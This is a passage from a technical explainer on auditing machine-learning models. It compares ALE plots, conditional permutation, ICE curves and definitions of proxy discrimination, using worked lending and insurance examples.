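4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the result so that its mean is zero.

If z_k is the upper edge of interval k and n_k the number of cases in it, the height of the plot at the end of interval K, before the shift, is

ALE(z_K) = Σ_{k=1…K} (1/n_k) × Σ_{i in interval k} [f(z_k, x_C^(i)) − f(z_{k−1}, x_C^(i))]

In the forest of two trees, suppose the intervals for house price end at 100, 200, 300 and 400. The only borrower between 200 and 300 is the one who earns 60. The forest predicts 0.5 for this borrower at a price of 200 and 0.7 at 300. Predictions don't change within the other intervals, so the plot has a single step of 0.2. ALE therefore confirms, without pairing an income of 80 with a price of 100, that the forest relies on house price.

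Apley tested the method on neural networks trained on 200 points from the formula Y = X1 + X2² + noise, with X1 and X2 nearly equal. Over 50 repetitions, the ALE plots stayed close to the true effects, while many of the PD plots were too inaccurate to be useful. The networks still predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated r² of 0.965 to 0.975 against a theoretical 0.972. High accuracy on test data therefore doesn't show that a model's ICE curves are reliable far from the data, because the test cases lie in the same narrow band as the training cases.

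However, an ALE plot is an average, so opposite effects can cancel again. In the simulation where X2 has a slope of −5 or +5 depending on X3, each slope applies to about half the cases in every interval, so the ALE plot for X2 is flat. ALE also misses responses that occur only far from the data. If a model penalized applicants only when they earned 80 or more and lived where prices were 100 or less, none of the four borrowers would reveal the penalty, but the ICE curve for the borrower who earns 80 would. Short moves don't help much with a two-valued feature either, because Ana can only be moved all the way from north to south.

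Correlation can make ALE and PD plots differ even when both describe the model correctly. Apley considers f = x1·x2, where both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. The PD plot for x1 is flat, the ALE plot is the parabola ρ(x1² − 1), and each ICE curve is a straight line whose slope is that case's value of x2. Apley regards the choice between ALE and PD as largely academic here, because nobody should read single-feature effects in isolation when the interaction is strong.

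Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, partly address cancellation. They keep the individual local differences separate and join those from similar cases in neighbouring intervals, which produces many accumulated curves instead of one. They measure importance by the variance of the whole collection. This variance is at least as large as that of the ordinary ALE plot, and the two are equal only if the feature doesn't interact with the others.

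### Conditional permutation and retraining

Conditional permutation shuffles a feature only among cases whose other features are similar. House prices would move between people with about the same income, so high earners would keep prices that high earners really have. Retraining goes further, by deleting the feature, fitting a new model and measuring how much accuracy falls. Hooker and Mentch recommend both approaches. For the forest of two trees, they give a different answer from the plots:

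| Method | What changes | Result for house price |
|---|---|---|
| ICE curve, borrower earning 80 | Price falls from 400 to 100 | Prediction falls by 0.2 |
| ALE plot | Price moves from 200 to 300 for the borrower earning 60 | Step of 0.2 |
| Conditional permutation | Borrowers with the same income swap prices | No change |
| Retraining without house price | Both trees now split on income | No loss of accuracy |

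Conditional permutation detects no reliance on house price because income determines house price exactly in these data. Retraining without house price detects none because income can replace it. Neither result means that the original forest ignores house price, which would affect its prediction for an applicant who earns 80 and lives in a cheap neighbourhood. Retraining shows whether accurate predictions require house price, not whether the current model uses it, so it suits a lender deciding whether it could do without the feature.

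The same problem arises with less extreme correlations. For a linear model in which two standardized features have correlation ρ, Zhu and Apley calculate that conditional permutation gives a feature with coefficient b an importance of

2b²(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9, this is 19% of its value without correlation. A feature with a coefficient of 1 then scores 0.38, while an uncorrelated feature with a coefficient of 0.5 scores 0.5. Zhu and Apley consider this understatement as serious as the extrapolation that the method avoids, partly because the correlation may weaken in future. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports simulations at ρ = 0.8 in which retraining without a feature also understated the importance of correlated features.

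Hooker and Mentch acknowledge the effect and prove that, for linear models, retraining and conditional permutation reduce importance in essentially the same way. In a forest they trained on real data to predict hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation but low when they shuffled it and retrained. Other weather columns could probably supply much of the same information, which would make temperature dispensable to a retrained forest, but the original forest could still depend on it heavily.

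Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026), in *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, draw the same distinction between the information in the data and the information a model uses. They study models that infer the composition of planets' atmospheres from their spectra, and say that only probing a model reveals which information it uses. They also reject changing one wavelength at a time, since it easily produces a physically impossible spectrum.

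Positive results from the conditional methods are more informative than scores of zero, which leave open whether the model relies on the feature. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) proves that a nonzero score in a family of such measures implies a dependence in the model as well as in the data. An auditor can therefore treat a clear loss of accuracy after conditional permutation as good evidence that the model relies on the feature in ways that affect realistic cases.

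Borgonovo and colleagues improve the shuffling method. They convert each feature to a normal scale, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, add the shuffled errors to the predictions and return to the original scale. If a Gaussian copula describes how the features are related (roughly, if the converted features behave like correlated normal variables), the new cases provably follow the same distribution as the real ones. When they repeated the ten-feature test at a correlation of 0.9, the results for the linear model and the neural network nearly matched the values they had calculated as correct. The forest's results varied more.

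But their correct values don't follow the ranking by coefficients used in Hooker and Mentch's first test. They put the correct importance at 0.033 for x1 and x2, 0.176 for x3, x4 and x5, and 0.044 for x7, whose coefficient is half as large as those of the other five. These values measure what a feature adds once the others are known. One of their ALE-based measures gave x1 to x5 equal importance, and they note that it treats x1 and x2 as if uncorrelated. Equal importance is the right answer for an auditor who wants to know how strongly the model responds to each feature, because the five coefficients are equal.

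### How much the type of model matters

The damage from extrapolation varies greatly between models. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features to the Boston house prices, and it explained about 92% of the variation in the test data. Shuffling a zoning variable freely raised the model's squared error by about 220, although the total variance of the prices was only 84.3. Their restricted shuffling raised the error by 0.72. A second restricted method, which replaces the feature with an artificial copy, raised it by 54, so the size of the correction depends heavily on the method. For a random forest on the same data, restricting the shuffling made much less difference.

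Hooker and Mentch's guarantee for linear models doesn't cover this regression, because its interaction terms can multiply two values that never occur together. Borgonovo and colleagues obtained a prediction of about −1,000 while computing Shapley values for a house whose actual price in the data was 8.8. An ICE curve could pass through similar points. It would correctly show the model's output at those points, but a drop to −1,000 would be very weak evidence of how the model treats real houses.

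Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that if all the features are independent, PD plots give the sum of single-feature curves that comes closest to the model's predictions in mean squared error. This sum starts from the average prediction and adds, for each feature, the amount by which its PD plot lies above or below that average. The proof uses the fact that, under independence, people with a given value of one feature have the same mix of other features as everyone else, so the PD plot equals the average prediction for people with that value. The sum misses only interactions between features, which no set of single-feature averages could capture.

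This result suggests a test for dependence between features. If the features are independent, multiplying each PD curve by its own fitted coefficient cannot improve the summary except by chance. Selbæk and Hammer tried this on simulated data. With independent features, the gain in R² was within 0.4% of zero for three types of model and slightly negative for random forests. At a correlation of 0.85, the gain was 59% for neural networks and 38% for support vector machines, both of which fit smooth functions, but only 7.1% for boosted trees and 3.9% for random forests.

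They suggest an explanation that they haven't tested. A tree's predictions can never leave the range of outcomes in its leaves, while a smooth model can produce far larger or smaller values away from the data. This fits the Boston results and suggests that auditors should look for different errors in different models. A forest's curves are unlikely to reach absurd values, but they can show a modest, plausible response to a feature that is only correlated with the real cause. A smooth model's curves may swing so widely that the extrapolation is obvious.

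Switching from PD to ALE plots may bring less benefit than the simulations suggest. On 13 real datasets, Selbæk and Hammer used each set of curves to reconstruct the models' predictions. The average R² was 0.713 for ALE and 0.702 for PD, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that ALE gains from handling correlation better but loses some of that advantage when features interact. They compared only averaged curves, so their results don't show whether ICE curves would have revealed reliance that both averages hide.

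## The case that a response to a feature does not show proxy use

Even if an auditor has confirmed that a postcode curve describes realistic applicants, the curve may not show that the model uses postcode as a proxy for race. Suppose a lender serves four equally large postcodes and approves everyone in postcodes 1 and 3 and nobody in 2 and 4. Every applicant then has the same ICE curve. If white people live in 1 and 2 and black people in 3 and 4, the lender approves half of each group. If white people instead live in 1 and 3 and black people in 2 and 4, the same model, with the same curves, approves every white applicant and no black applicants.

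Proxy use depends on both the model and the population, and the curves describe only the model. Tschantz imagines a feature whose correlation with a protected attribute is absent in the world, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. Whether a hiring tool that relies on this feature uses a proxy then depends on which population the auditor considers. Definitions of proxy use also differ in how much the auditor needs to know about the population.

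### Association and influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define proxy use by splitting a program into two parts. One part computes an intermediate quantity from the inputs, and the other uses that quantity to reach the decision. The program has proxy use of race if some split produces a quantity that meets two conditions:

- **Association:** in the population, the quantity and race each predict the other perfectly.
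- **Influence:** changing the quantity while the other inputs stay fixed can change the decision.

When the quantity is a single input such as postcode, any ICE curve that isn't flat meets the influence condition. The association condition doesn't involve the model's output, so an auditor could check it with census figures.

For Datta and colleagues, a proxy must predict the protected attribute and be predictable from it. If only the last digit of a zip code indicates race, they count the digit as a proxy but not the whole code, since race doesn't determine the other digits. Without this requirement, most machine-learned models would count as using proxies, because their inputs taken together can usually predict a protected attribute. Tschantz points out that the requirement has an odd result in a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, where a locker number reveals the user's sex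 but isn't a proxy for it, because sex doesn't reveal the locker number. Datta and colleagues replied that the number yields a proxy once someone uses it to work out the locker room.

Few real proxies are perfect, so a relaxed version of the definition sets a minimum for each condition. For a quantity Q and a protected attribute Z, the strength of the association is

1 − [H(Q|Z) + H(Z|Q)] / H(Q,Z)

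where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if Q and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For postcode and minority membership in the city of 200 applicants, each conditional entropy is 0.72 bits and the joint entropy is 1.72 bits. The association is therefore about 0.16, which looks low for a feature that identifies the right group for 160 of the 200.

Influence is the probability that a decision changes when the quantity's value is replaced with that of a randomly chosen person. If the lender approves at a probability of 0.5, only Ben's and Cara's decisions depend on their postcode. Two of the four applicants live in each area, so a random draw changes Ben's or Cara's decision half the time, and the average influence across all four applicants is 0.25. The auditor can calculate this from the ICE curves and the applicants' real postcodes.

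### Four banks

Datta and colleagues illustrate the definition with a bank that decides whom to offer home loans. Zip codes w1 and w2 are mostly white, and b1 and b2 are mostly black. The bank also knows whether each customer's interest in a loan is high or low, which is unrelated to race. They consider four policies:

- **Explicit use:** the bank uses race itself.
- **Inferred use:** the bank uses zip code in place of race.
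- **No use:** the bank selects w1 and b1, which might be suburbs, so its selection has no association with race.
- **Masked proxy use:** the bank favours white customers, but hides this by also making offers to people with little interest in a loan, who would probably decline.

They say that race and the outcome have no association under the masked policy, so the bank must make offers to the same share of white and black customers. If half of each group had low interest, making offers to all white customers and only to black customers with low interest would reach 100% of white customers and 50% of black customers. To close the gap, the bank must also refuse white customers with low interest. The rule is then to make an offer if the zip code is white and interest is high, or if the zip code is black and interest is low.

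The table shows the resulting curves, with 1 for an offer and 0 for no offer. It assumes that the four zip codes are the same size, that each contains only one race and that half of the customers in each have high interest.

| Policy | ICE curve over w1, w2, b1, b2 | PD plot for zip code | Offers to white / black customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Flat for everyone | Flat at 0.5 | 100% / 0% |
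| Inferred use | 1, 1, 0, 0 for everyone | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 100% / 0% |
| No use | 1, 0, 1, 0 for everyone | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 50% / 50% |
| Masked proxy use | High interest: 1, 1, 0, 0; low interest: 0, 0, 1, 1 | Flat at 0.5 | 50% / 50% |

Under the masked policy, neither the PD plot nor the comparison of offer rates would give any evidence against the bank. The ICE curves reveal the policy because they cross, with a white zip code helping customers who want a loan and hurting those who don't. Datta and colleagues argue that measuring associations from outside a program makes it hard to tell masked use from no use, which is why they inspect the code. ICE curves also work from outside the program, but they change its inputs instead of measuring associations. Together with a list of which zip codes are white, they can be used to distinguish these two policies. This only partly answers Datta and colleagues,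 because a single feature reveals race here, whereas several features may encode it jointly.

*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) gives another example in which equality of group averages does not rule out discrimination. Someone "repairs" a racially discriminatory policing model by lowering the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the group averages match. The members whose scores stay the same are no better off, and the discriminatory model is still part of the repaired one.

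### Why Datta and colleagues require the program

Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can have all four of these properties:

1. If the protected attribute is an input and influences the output, the model has proxy use.
2. Replacing an input with an exact prediction of it from the other inputs doesn't remove proxy use.
3. Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
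4. If the inputs are independent of the protected attribute, there is no proxy use.

A small example shows the conflict. Applicants answer two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations are equally common. Applicants belong to the minority exactly when their two answers differ, so neither answer alone gives any information about group membership. A lender approves applicants who either answered yes to question 2 or belong to the minority, but not both. By property 1, this is proxy use.

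Now the lender deletes the group column and works out membership from the two answers. By property 2, proxy use remains. But the lender approves exactly the people who answered yes to question 1:

| Question 1 | Question 2 | Minority? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approve |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| No | No | No | Refuse |

Question 2 makes no difference, so by property 3 we can drop it. The answer to question 1 is independent of group membership, so by property 4 there is no proxy use. This contradicts property 2.

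A lender whose code infers group membership and then cancels it out has the same ICE curves as one whose code only reads the answer to question 1. Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by looking for the intermediate step in the program's text, so they would find proxy use only in the code that infers membership. The distinction matters if a rule forbids lenders from inferring race, but much less if the concern is how lenders treat people, because both programs make the same decision about every possible applicant.

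Inspecting the code also requires cooperation. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) applies the same definition to a retailer that infers pregnancy from purchases. It assumes that the auditor has the model and knows the distribution of the data, and that the company isn't trying to evade detection.

Even with full access, someone has to judge whether a proxy use is acceptable. Datta and colleagues leave this to human experts, noting that business necessity can excuse some uses. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele, which is associated with race and helps predict sickle cell anaemia. It would be strange to call the test a proxy for race when it bears directly on the disease. Association and influence therefore seem too weak to define proxy use, because it also matters why the feature helps the prediction.

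### When half the slope is inference

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, build that reason into their definition. In their main example, a customer characteristic X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a protected attribute D is either 0 or 1. The probability that D = 1 equals X, and the expected cost of a customer's claims is 1/2 + X + D. The insurer may not use D, so it charges the expected cost given X alone:

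1/2 + X + P(D = 1 | X) = 1/2 + 2X

X is the only feature, so every customer has the same ICE curve, a line with a slope of 2. If X rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the price rises from 0.9 to 1.9. Half of this increase comes from the higher cost of a larger X within each group. The other half comes from the rise in the chance that D = 1, from 20% to 70%.

Suppose that at another insurer, X and D are related in the same way, but the expected cost is 1/2 + 2X regardless of D. The price is again 1/2 + 2X, so the curve is identical. But once X is known, D adds nothing to the prediction, and the price doesn't depend on guessing D.

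| | Cost depends on D | Cost ignores D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1/2 + X + D | 1/2 + 2X |
| Price without D | 1/2 + 2X | 1/2 + 2X |
| Slope of the ICE curve | 2 | 2 |
| Average price, D = 0 and D = 1 | 1.17 and 1.83 | 1.17 and 1.83 |
| Expected cost at X = 0.5, D = 0 and D = 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Demographic unfairness | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Proxy discrimination | 1/4 | 0 |

The two insurers differ only in their costs and in the proxy discrimination measure. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to compare customers with the same X across groups, which requires claims records that include D.

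Lindholm and colleagues' measure of demographic unfairness is the share of the variance in prices that lies between groups:

Var(E[price | D]) / Var(price)

The group averages are each 1/3 away from the overall average of 1.5, so the variance between groups is 1/9. The total variance is 1/3, which gives a ratio of 1/3. This calculation doesn't use the claims costs, so it gives the same answer for both insurers.

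The measure of proxy discrimination compares the price with the closest one that doesn't infer D. Write μ(X, d) for the expected cost of a customer with characteristic X in group d. The permitted prices have the form

c + v₀ × μ(X, 0) + v₁ × μ(X, 1)

where c is any constant, and the weights v₀ and v₁ are at least 0, add up to no more than 1 and don't depend on X. When cost depends on D, the two expected costs are 1/2 + X and 3/2 + X, so no permitted price has a slope above 1. The closest is 1 + X. It differs from the actual price by X − 1/2, which has a variance of 1/12, and dividing by the price's variance of 1/3 gives 1/4. Half the slope accounts for only a quarter of the variance because variance depends on the square of the slope.

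A customer with X = 0.9 pays 2.3, compared with 1.9 under the closest permitted price. The customer pays the extra 0.4 even if D = 0, because they resemble the other group. Lindholm and colleagues also consider an insurer that charges 3X. Its average price is the same, but it charges customers with a high X even more and has a proxy discrimination score of 4/9.

Removing proxy discrimination doesn't make the groups' prices equal. A price of 1 + X reduces the difference in average prices from 2/3 to 1/3, but its demographic unfairness stays at 1/3 because the total variance shrinks in the same proportion.

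Yeom and colleagues' definition for linear models treats the two insurers alike. It measures a component's association by its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence by its variance divided by the prediction's variance. The price 1/2 + 2X has an association of 1/3 and an influence of 1 whether or not cost depends on D. Lindholm and colleagues' approach is closer to the ordinary idea of one thing standing in for another, and it gives a more sensible answer for the sickle cell test. But it takes recorded costs as given. Yeom and colleagues mention the concern that past discrimination may have affected outcomes, in which case a score of zero would be less reassuring.

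Tschantz's survey describes a related idea, substitution, in which a model uses a proxy because it can't use the protected attribute. To test for this, one could refit the model with D included and see whether the curve for X becomes less steep. The slope would fall from 2 to 1 where cost depends on D, and stay at 2 where it doesn't. Refitting is poor evidence of whether the original model relies on a feature, but it can help explain why the model does.

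### Motor insurance and ethnicity

Lindholm and colleagues applied their measures to motor insurance data from around the turn of the century, covering 41,608 claims over 165,511 policy-years. The insurer recorded customers' ethnicity but didn't use it to set prices. The researchers replaced the ethnic categories with random codes from 1 to 5. Customers with code 1 made about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, while the other groups made between 23 and 26. The researchers used a neural network's predicted claim frequencies as prices.

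| Price | Demographic unfairness | Proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ethnicity | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Leaves ethnicity out | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Averages over ethnicity with fixed weights | 0.0533 | 0 |

Leaving ethnicity out reduced both measures without eliminating either. The remaining proxy discrimination was under 0.3% of the variance in prices, so the typical distortion was about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. Removing proxy discrimination entirely lowered demographic unfairness only from 0.0639 to 0.0533, so most of the difference between groups had another source.

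The overall figure is small, but the effects on some customers were larger. Proxy discrimination was highest for drivers with code 1 who were around 20 years old. Covariate 17, a feature whose meaning the researchers don't disclose, contributed more than any other. One of its five levels applied to 17.1% of customers with code 1 but to no more than 1.8% of any other group. For some customers at that level, the price exceeded the closest permitted one by as much as 0.06 claims a year, when the average was 0.25.

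An ICE curve for covariate 17 would show how far the price moves between levels, but not how much of that movement comes from inferring ethnicity. The researchers needed ethnicity and claims data for the same customers to measure that. Lindholm and colleagues note that a suitable neural network can estimate the necessary quantities when only some records include ethnicity. This makes the method more practical, but it still requires some ethnicity data.

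### Splitting a price change into direct and proxy effects

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, separate the two sources of a price change by entering the customer's features twice:

ν(x, x′) = Σ_d μ(x, d) × P(D = d | X = x′)

The first argument, x, determines the expected cost for each group. The second, x′, serves only to estimate the customer's group. Setting both to the customer's real features gives the ordinary price without D. Changing only x gives the direct effect, and changing only x′ gives the proxy effect.

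In the example where cost depends on D, this becomes

ν(x, x′) = 1/2 + x + x′

so the slope of 2 splits into a direct effect of 1 and a proxy effect of 1. If cost ignores D, the formula is 1/2 + 2x and the proxy effect is zero.

The split also detects inference of D that makes a curve flatter. Suppose the probability that D = 1 is 0.75 − 0.5X, so it falls as X rises. The price is then 1.25 + 0.5X, which combines a direct effect of 1 with a proxy effect of −0.5. Lindholm and colleagues' measure is zero here because it permits any slope between 0 and 1. With a stronger negative relationship, the curve could be almost flat even though the price depended heavily on inferring D.

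Abootalebi and colleagues tested the method on two insurance datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. In a motor portfolio, women's expected claims were about 33% lower than those of otherwise similar men, and older policyholders were slightly less likely to be women. Part of the effect of age on the price therefore came from inferring gender. This proxy effect was much smaller than the direct effect of age, which remained larger even when the researchers made the relationship between age and gender about ten times as strong.

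Their other dataset had eleven features, all categorical, so slopes had no natural meaning. For 1,000 policyholders, they changed one feature at a time, as an ICE curve does. To split the effect of each change into direct and proxy parts, they converted the categories into numerical coordinates, moved gradually from the old profile to the new one and added up each part along the way. Ignoring sign, the median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium and the median proxy effect was 0.24%.

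A feature's direct effect on the price and its effect as a proxy for gender sometimes had opposite signs. One category was associated with fewer claims but also with being a woman, and women had about 7.7% more expected claims than otherwise similar men. Moving a policyholder into this category lowers the price directly, while the inference about gender raises it slightly. An ICE curve would show only the net decrease.

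The method splits the price implied by the estimated group costs and probabilities, which may differ from the price an insurer charges. If an insurer charged 3X in the original example, the split would still account for a slope of only 2. Lindholm and colleagues' measure works with any set of prices, so it is better suited to an outside audit of such an insurer.

### What happens when other features respond

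In reality, a change in one feature may alter others that an ICE curve holds fixed. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxy discrimination in terms of this larger effect. A proxy P is a feature that the protected attribute influences and that the auditor has decided should not affect the prediction R. There is no proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′,

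P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The notation do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p and letting everything it causes change as a result. Tschantz gives two examples in which this total effect disagrees with the effect of changing one input:

| Model | How the other feature responds | ICE curve as P goes from 0 to 1 | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P + X₁ | X₁ = −P | Rises by 1 | 0 |
| X₁ | X₁ = P | Flat | 1 |

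In the model P + X₁, the change in X₁ cancels the change in P, so Kilbertus and colleagues would find no proxy discrimination. In the model that uses only X₁, the proxy P still affects the prediction through X₁. The curve for P can therefore be flat when there is proxy discrimination, and it can be steep because the model uses P to cancel the proxy's effect through X₁.

Kilbertus and colleagues use this cancellation to repair a model. If raising the proxy by one unit raises another feature by 2, and the model gives that feature a weight of 0.1, then a weight of −0.2 on the proxy makes the proxy's total effect zero. An auditor looking only at the ICE curves would see the repaired model respond to the proxy and might wrongly conclude that the repair had introduced the problem.

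The definition is also lenient in that the masked bank policy passes. If zip code doesn't affect interest in a loan, setting everyone's zip code to a white area leads to offers for half the customers, and so does setting it to a black area. Kilbertus and colleagues also define individual proxy discrimination, which compares predictions for different values of the proxy among people whose other features are the same. The prediction depends only on the proxy and those features, so a model passes this test when its ICE curves for the proxy are flat in every context that can occur. The masked bank fails because its curves are not. Once the auditor has decided which feature is the proxy, ICE curves measure exactly what this definition requires.

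Loftus, Hansen and Bynum, in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fairness*, turn the causal approach into four kinds of causal dependence plot:

- A total dependence plot changes a feature and lets everything it causes respond.
- A natural direct dependence plot holds those responses fixed, which is what a PD plot does.
- A natural indirect dependence plot shows only the effect that passes through other features.
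- A partially controlled dependence plot holds some chosen features fixed and lets the others respond.

In their simulation, a feature X affects an intermediate feature M, and both affect the outcome:

M = X³/2 + noise

Y = M² − X²/2 + noise

Suppose the model has learned the formula for Y exactly. If X goes from 0 to 2 while M stays fixed, the prediction falls by 2, so every ICE curve and the PD plot fall by 2. If M also responds to X, the average of M² rises by 16, so the average prediction rises by 14. The direct and total effects have opposite signs, though both describe the same model correctly.

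### What the auditor must know about causes

To draw a total dependence plot, an auditor needs to know which features the proxy affects and how strongly. Data on the features usually can't determine this. Suppose race influences both a proxy and another feature. Each equals race plus independent noise, and race and both noise terms have a variance of 1. A regression of the feature on the proxy gives a slope of 1/2, although changing the proxy wouldn't change the feature at all. An auditor who mistook this slope for a causal effect would calculate the wrong total effect.

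Kilbertus and colleagues prove a related limit for cases where a protected attribute affects a decision partly through an acceptable route. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate but applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women's rate was slightly higher than men's. An auditor who accepts choice of department as an explanation would still want to know whether gender affects decisions in other ways. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two causal models that produce exactly the same data, although only one includes such an effect, so no statistic calculated from the data can distinguish them without further assumptions.

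In the lender example, the auditor would need to know whether living in the south reduces people's incomes, perhaps because there are fewer jobs nearby, or whether people with low incomes move there because housing is cheaper. If postcode does not affect income or any other input, the PD plot already shows the average total effect of postcode. If living in the south does reduce income, the plot leaves out the part of the effect that passes through income. Records of where people live and what they earn could look the same in both cases.

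## Which interactions single-feature changes show and which they miss

Even if the causes were known, changing one feature at a time can miss ways the model depends on several features together. The following examples use classifiers with two or three features, each equal to 0 or 1, which are small enough to check completely. Z is the protected attribute, equal to 1 for minority applicants and 0 for everyone else, and each group makes up half of the applicants. The model doesn't receive Z as an input. An output of 1 means that the lender refuses the loan. Because each feature has only two values, an ICE curve has only two points, and it moves if the outputs at those points differ.

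### Two features that identify the group only together

Suppose a town has an eastern and a western district, and two kinds of school. In the east, minority families use the church schools and everyone else uses the state schools. In the west it is the other way round. All four combinations of district and school are equally common. The feature x1 is 1 for the west and 0 for the east, and x2 is 1 for a church school and 0 for a state school. An applicant belongs to the minority when exactly one of the two features is 1, so Z is the exclusive-or (XOR) of x1 and x2. The lender's model computes this XOR and refuses every minority applicant.

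| District (x1) | School (x2) | Z | Output | Output if only the district changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East (0) | State (0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| East (0) | Church (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| West (1) | State (0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| West (1) | Church (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing the district reverses the decision for everyone. From east to west, the curve rises from 0 to 1 for people from state schools and falls from 1 to 0 for people from church schools. Half the curves rise and half fall, so the PD plot is flat at 0.5, much as opposite slopes cancelled in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues. The curves for school show the same pattern.

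The ICE curves therefore show that the model relies on both features. But as in the earlier lending example with two yes-or-no questions, neither feature alone gives any information about Z. An auditor who checked each one separately for a link with the protected attribute would find none. The association score of Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues is 0 for either feature and 1 for the quantity "x1 XOR x2". Adding features makes this worse. If Z is 1 whenever an odd number of three independent features equal 1, even two of the features together give no information about Z, although none of the ICE curves is flat.

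A different single-feature test does catch the model if the auditor knows Z. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick replace one input with a random draw from the population and measure how much a quantity changes, such as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. In the town, the lender refuses everyone in the minority and nobody else. When districts are drawn at random, it refuses half of each group, so the gap disappears and district has the highest possible influence on it. Datta, Sen and Zick call it straightforward that features with a high influence on group disparity are proxy variables, which they describe as variables associated with a protected attribute. XOR is a counterexample if each variable must have that association on its own, because district has no association with Z. It doesn't contradict the claim if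 a proxy can be a combination of features.

One numerical summary of ICE curves also fails to detect the interaction in XOR. Palar and colleagues measure how much each curve varies and take large differences in this amount between cases as a sign of interaction. Every XOR curve varies by the same amount, so the difference is zero, as it would be for a model with no interactions. They point out this ambiguity and advise looking at the curves. The gap between their ICE and PD importance figures would also resolve it.

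### Two copies of the same signal

Now suppose that segregation in the town is complete, so district and school both equal Z. Only two kinds of applicant exist, (0,0) and (1,1). A model that refuses exactly the minority must output 0 for the first and 1 for the second, but the data leave it free to do anything with (1,0) and (0,1). That gives four possible models:

| Model refuses if | (1,0) | (0,1) | District curves that move | School curves that move |
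|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is 1 (OR) | Refuse | Refuse | Z = 0 only | Z = 0 only |
| Both features are 1 (AND) | Approve | Approve | Z = 1 only | Z = 1 only |
| District is 1 | Refuse | Approve | All | None |
| School is 1 | Approve | Refuse | None | All |

All four treat every real applicant identically. Their curves differ only because of their outputs for two kinds of applicant who don't exist.

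The curves move for the refused half of applicants under AND and for the approved half under OR. Under AND, changing either feature would get a refused applicant's loan approved. Under OR, either feature is enough for a refusal, so changing one has no effect while the other stays at 1. An auditor who investigates a refused applicant's complaint by plotting that person's curves would therefore find them all flat under OR, and might dismiss the complaint. If the minority made up 10% of applicants instead of half, the curves would move for 90% of applicants under OR and 10% under AND.

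*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) builds the OR pattern to test explanation methods. It optimizes two features of an input until either alone is sufficient for the model's output, so removing one has no effect while the other is present. By its standard, a good explanation gives both features equal credit. The two flat curves of a refused applicant treat district and school equally but give neither any credit.

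Philosophers and computer scientists face the same difficulty in defining causes. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it anyway. If a cause must be necessary for the outcome, Suzy's throw isn't a cause. Chockler and Halpern avoid this conclusion by allowing other facts to change first. If Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw. Similarly, in the OR model, setting the applicant's school to 0 and then varying the district produces a curve that isn't flat.

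The last two models in the table also raise the question of whether a method should distinguish between perfect copies at all. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues that a reliable explanation method should not arbitrarily favour one of two features that carry the same information, and notes that many methods based on changing single features do. By that standard, the curves for the district-only model are defective, because they move for district and stay flat for school. But an auditor has good reason to prefer curves that show which feature the model uses. Datta, Sen and Zick imagine a moving company whose hiring software receives two correlated features, gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. Randomizing gender leaves the share of women hired at 20%, while randomizing lifting ability raises it. The software therefore uses lifting ability, and the company may have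 a legal defence that it would lack if the software used gender.

### Three copies and a majority vote

Suppose there is a third feature, x3, the language the applicant used to fill in the form, and all three features equal Z. The lender refuses anyone with at least two features equal to 1. Every real applicant has the values (0,0,0) or (1,1,1), so the lender again refuses exactly the minority.

For (0,0,0), changing any one feature leaves one 1 and two 0s, and the lender still approves the application. For (1,1,1), changing any one feature leaves two 1s and one 0, and the lender still refuses. Every ICE curve and PD plot is therefore flat, even though the output equals the protected attribute for every applicant.

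With only two copies of a binary feature, at least one curve must move if the model's outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) differ. The combination (1,0) is one change away from both, so its output must differ from at least one of theirs. With three copies, the curves starting at (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) can all be flat even if the outputs at those two points differ. A single change from (0,0,0) gives a combination with one 1, and a single change from (1,1,1) gives a combination with two. These sets don't overlap, so the model can give every combination in the first set the same output as (0,0,0) and every combination in the second the same output as (1,1,1).

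In an election, the same thing happens whenever the winner has votes to spare. Chockler and Halpern consider a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody's vote had anything to do with it. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1)

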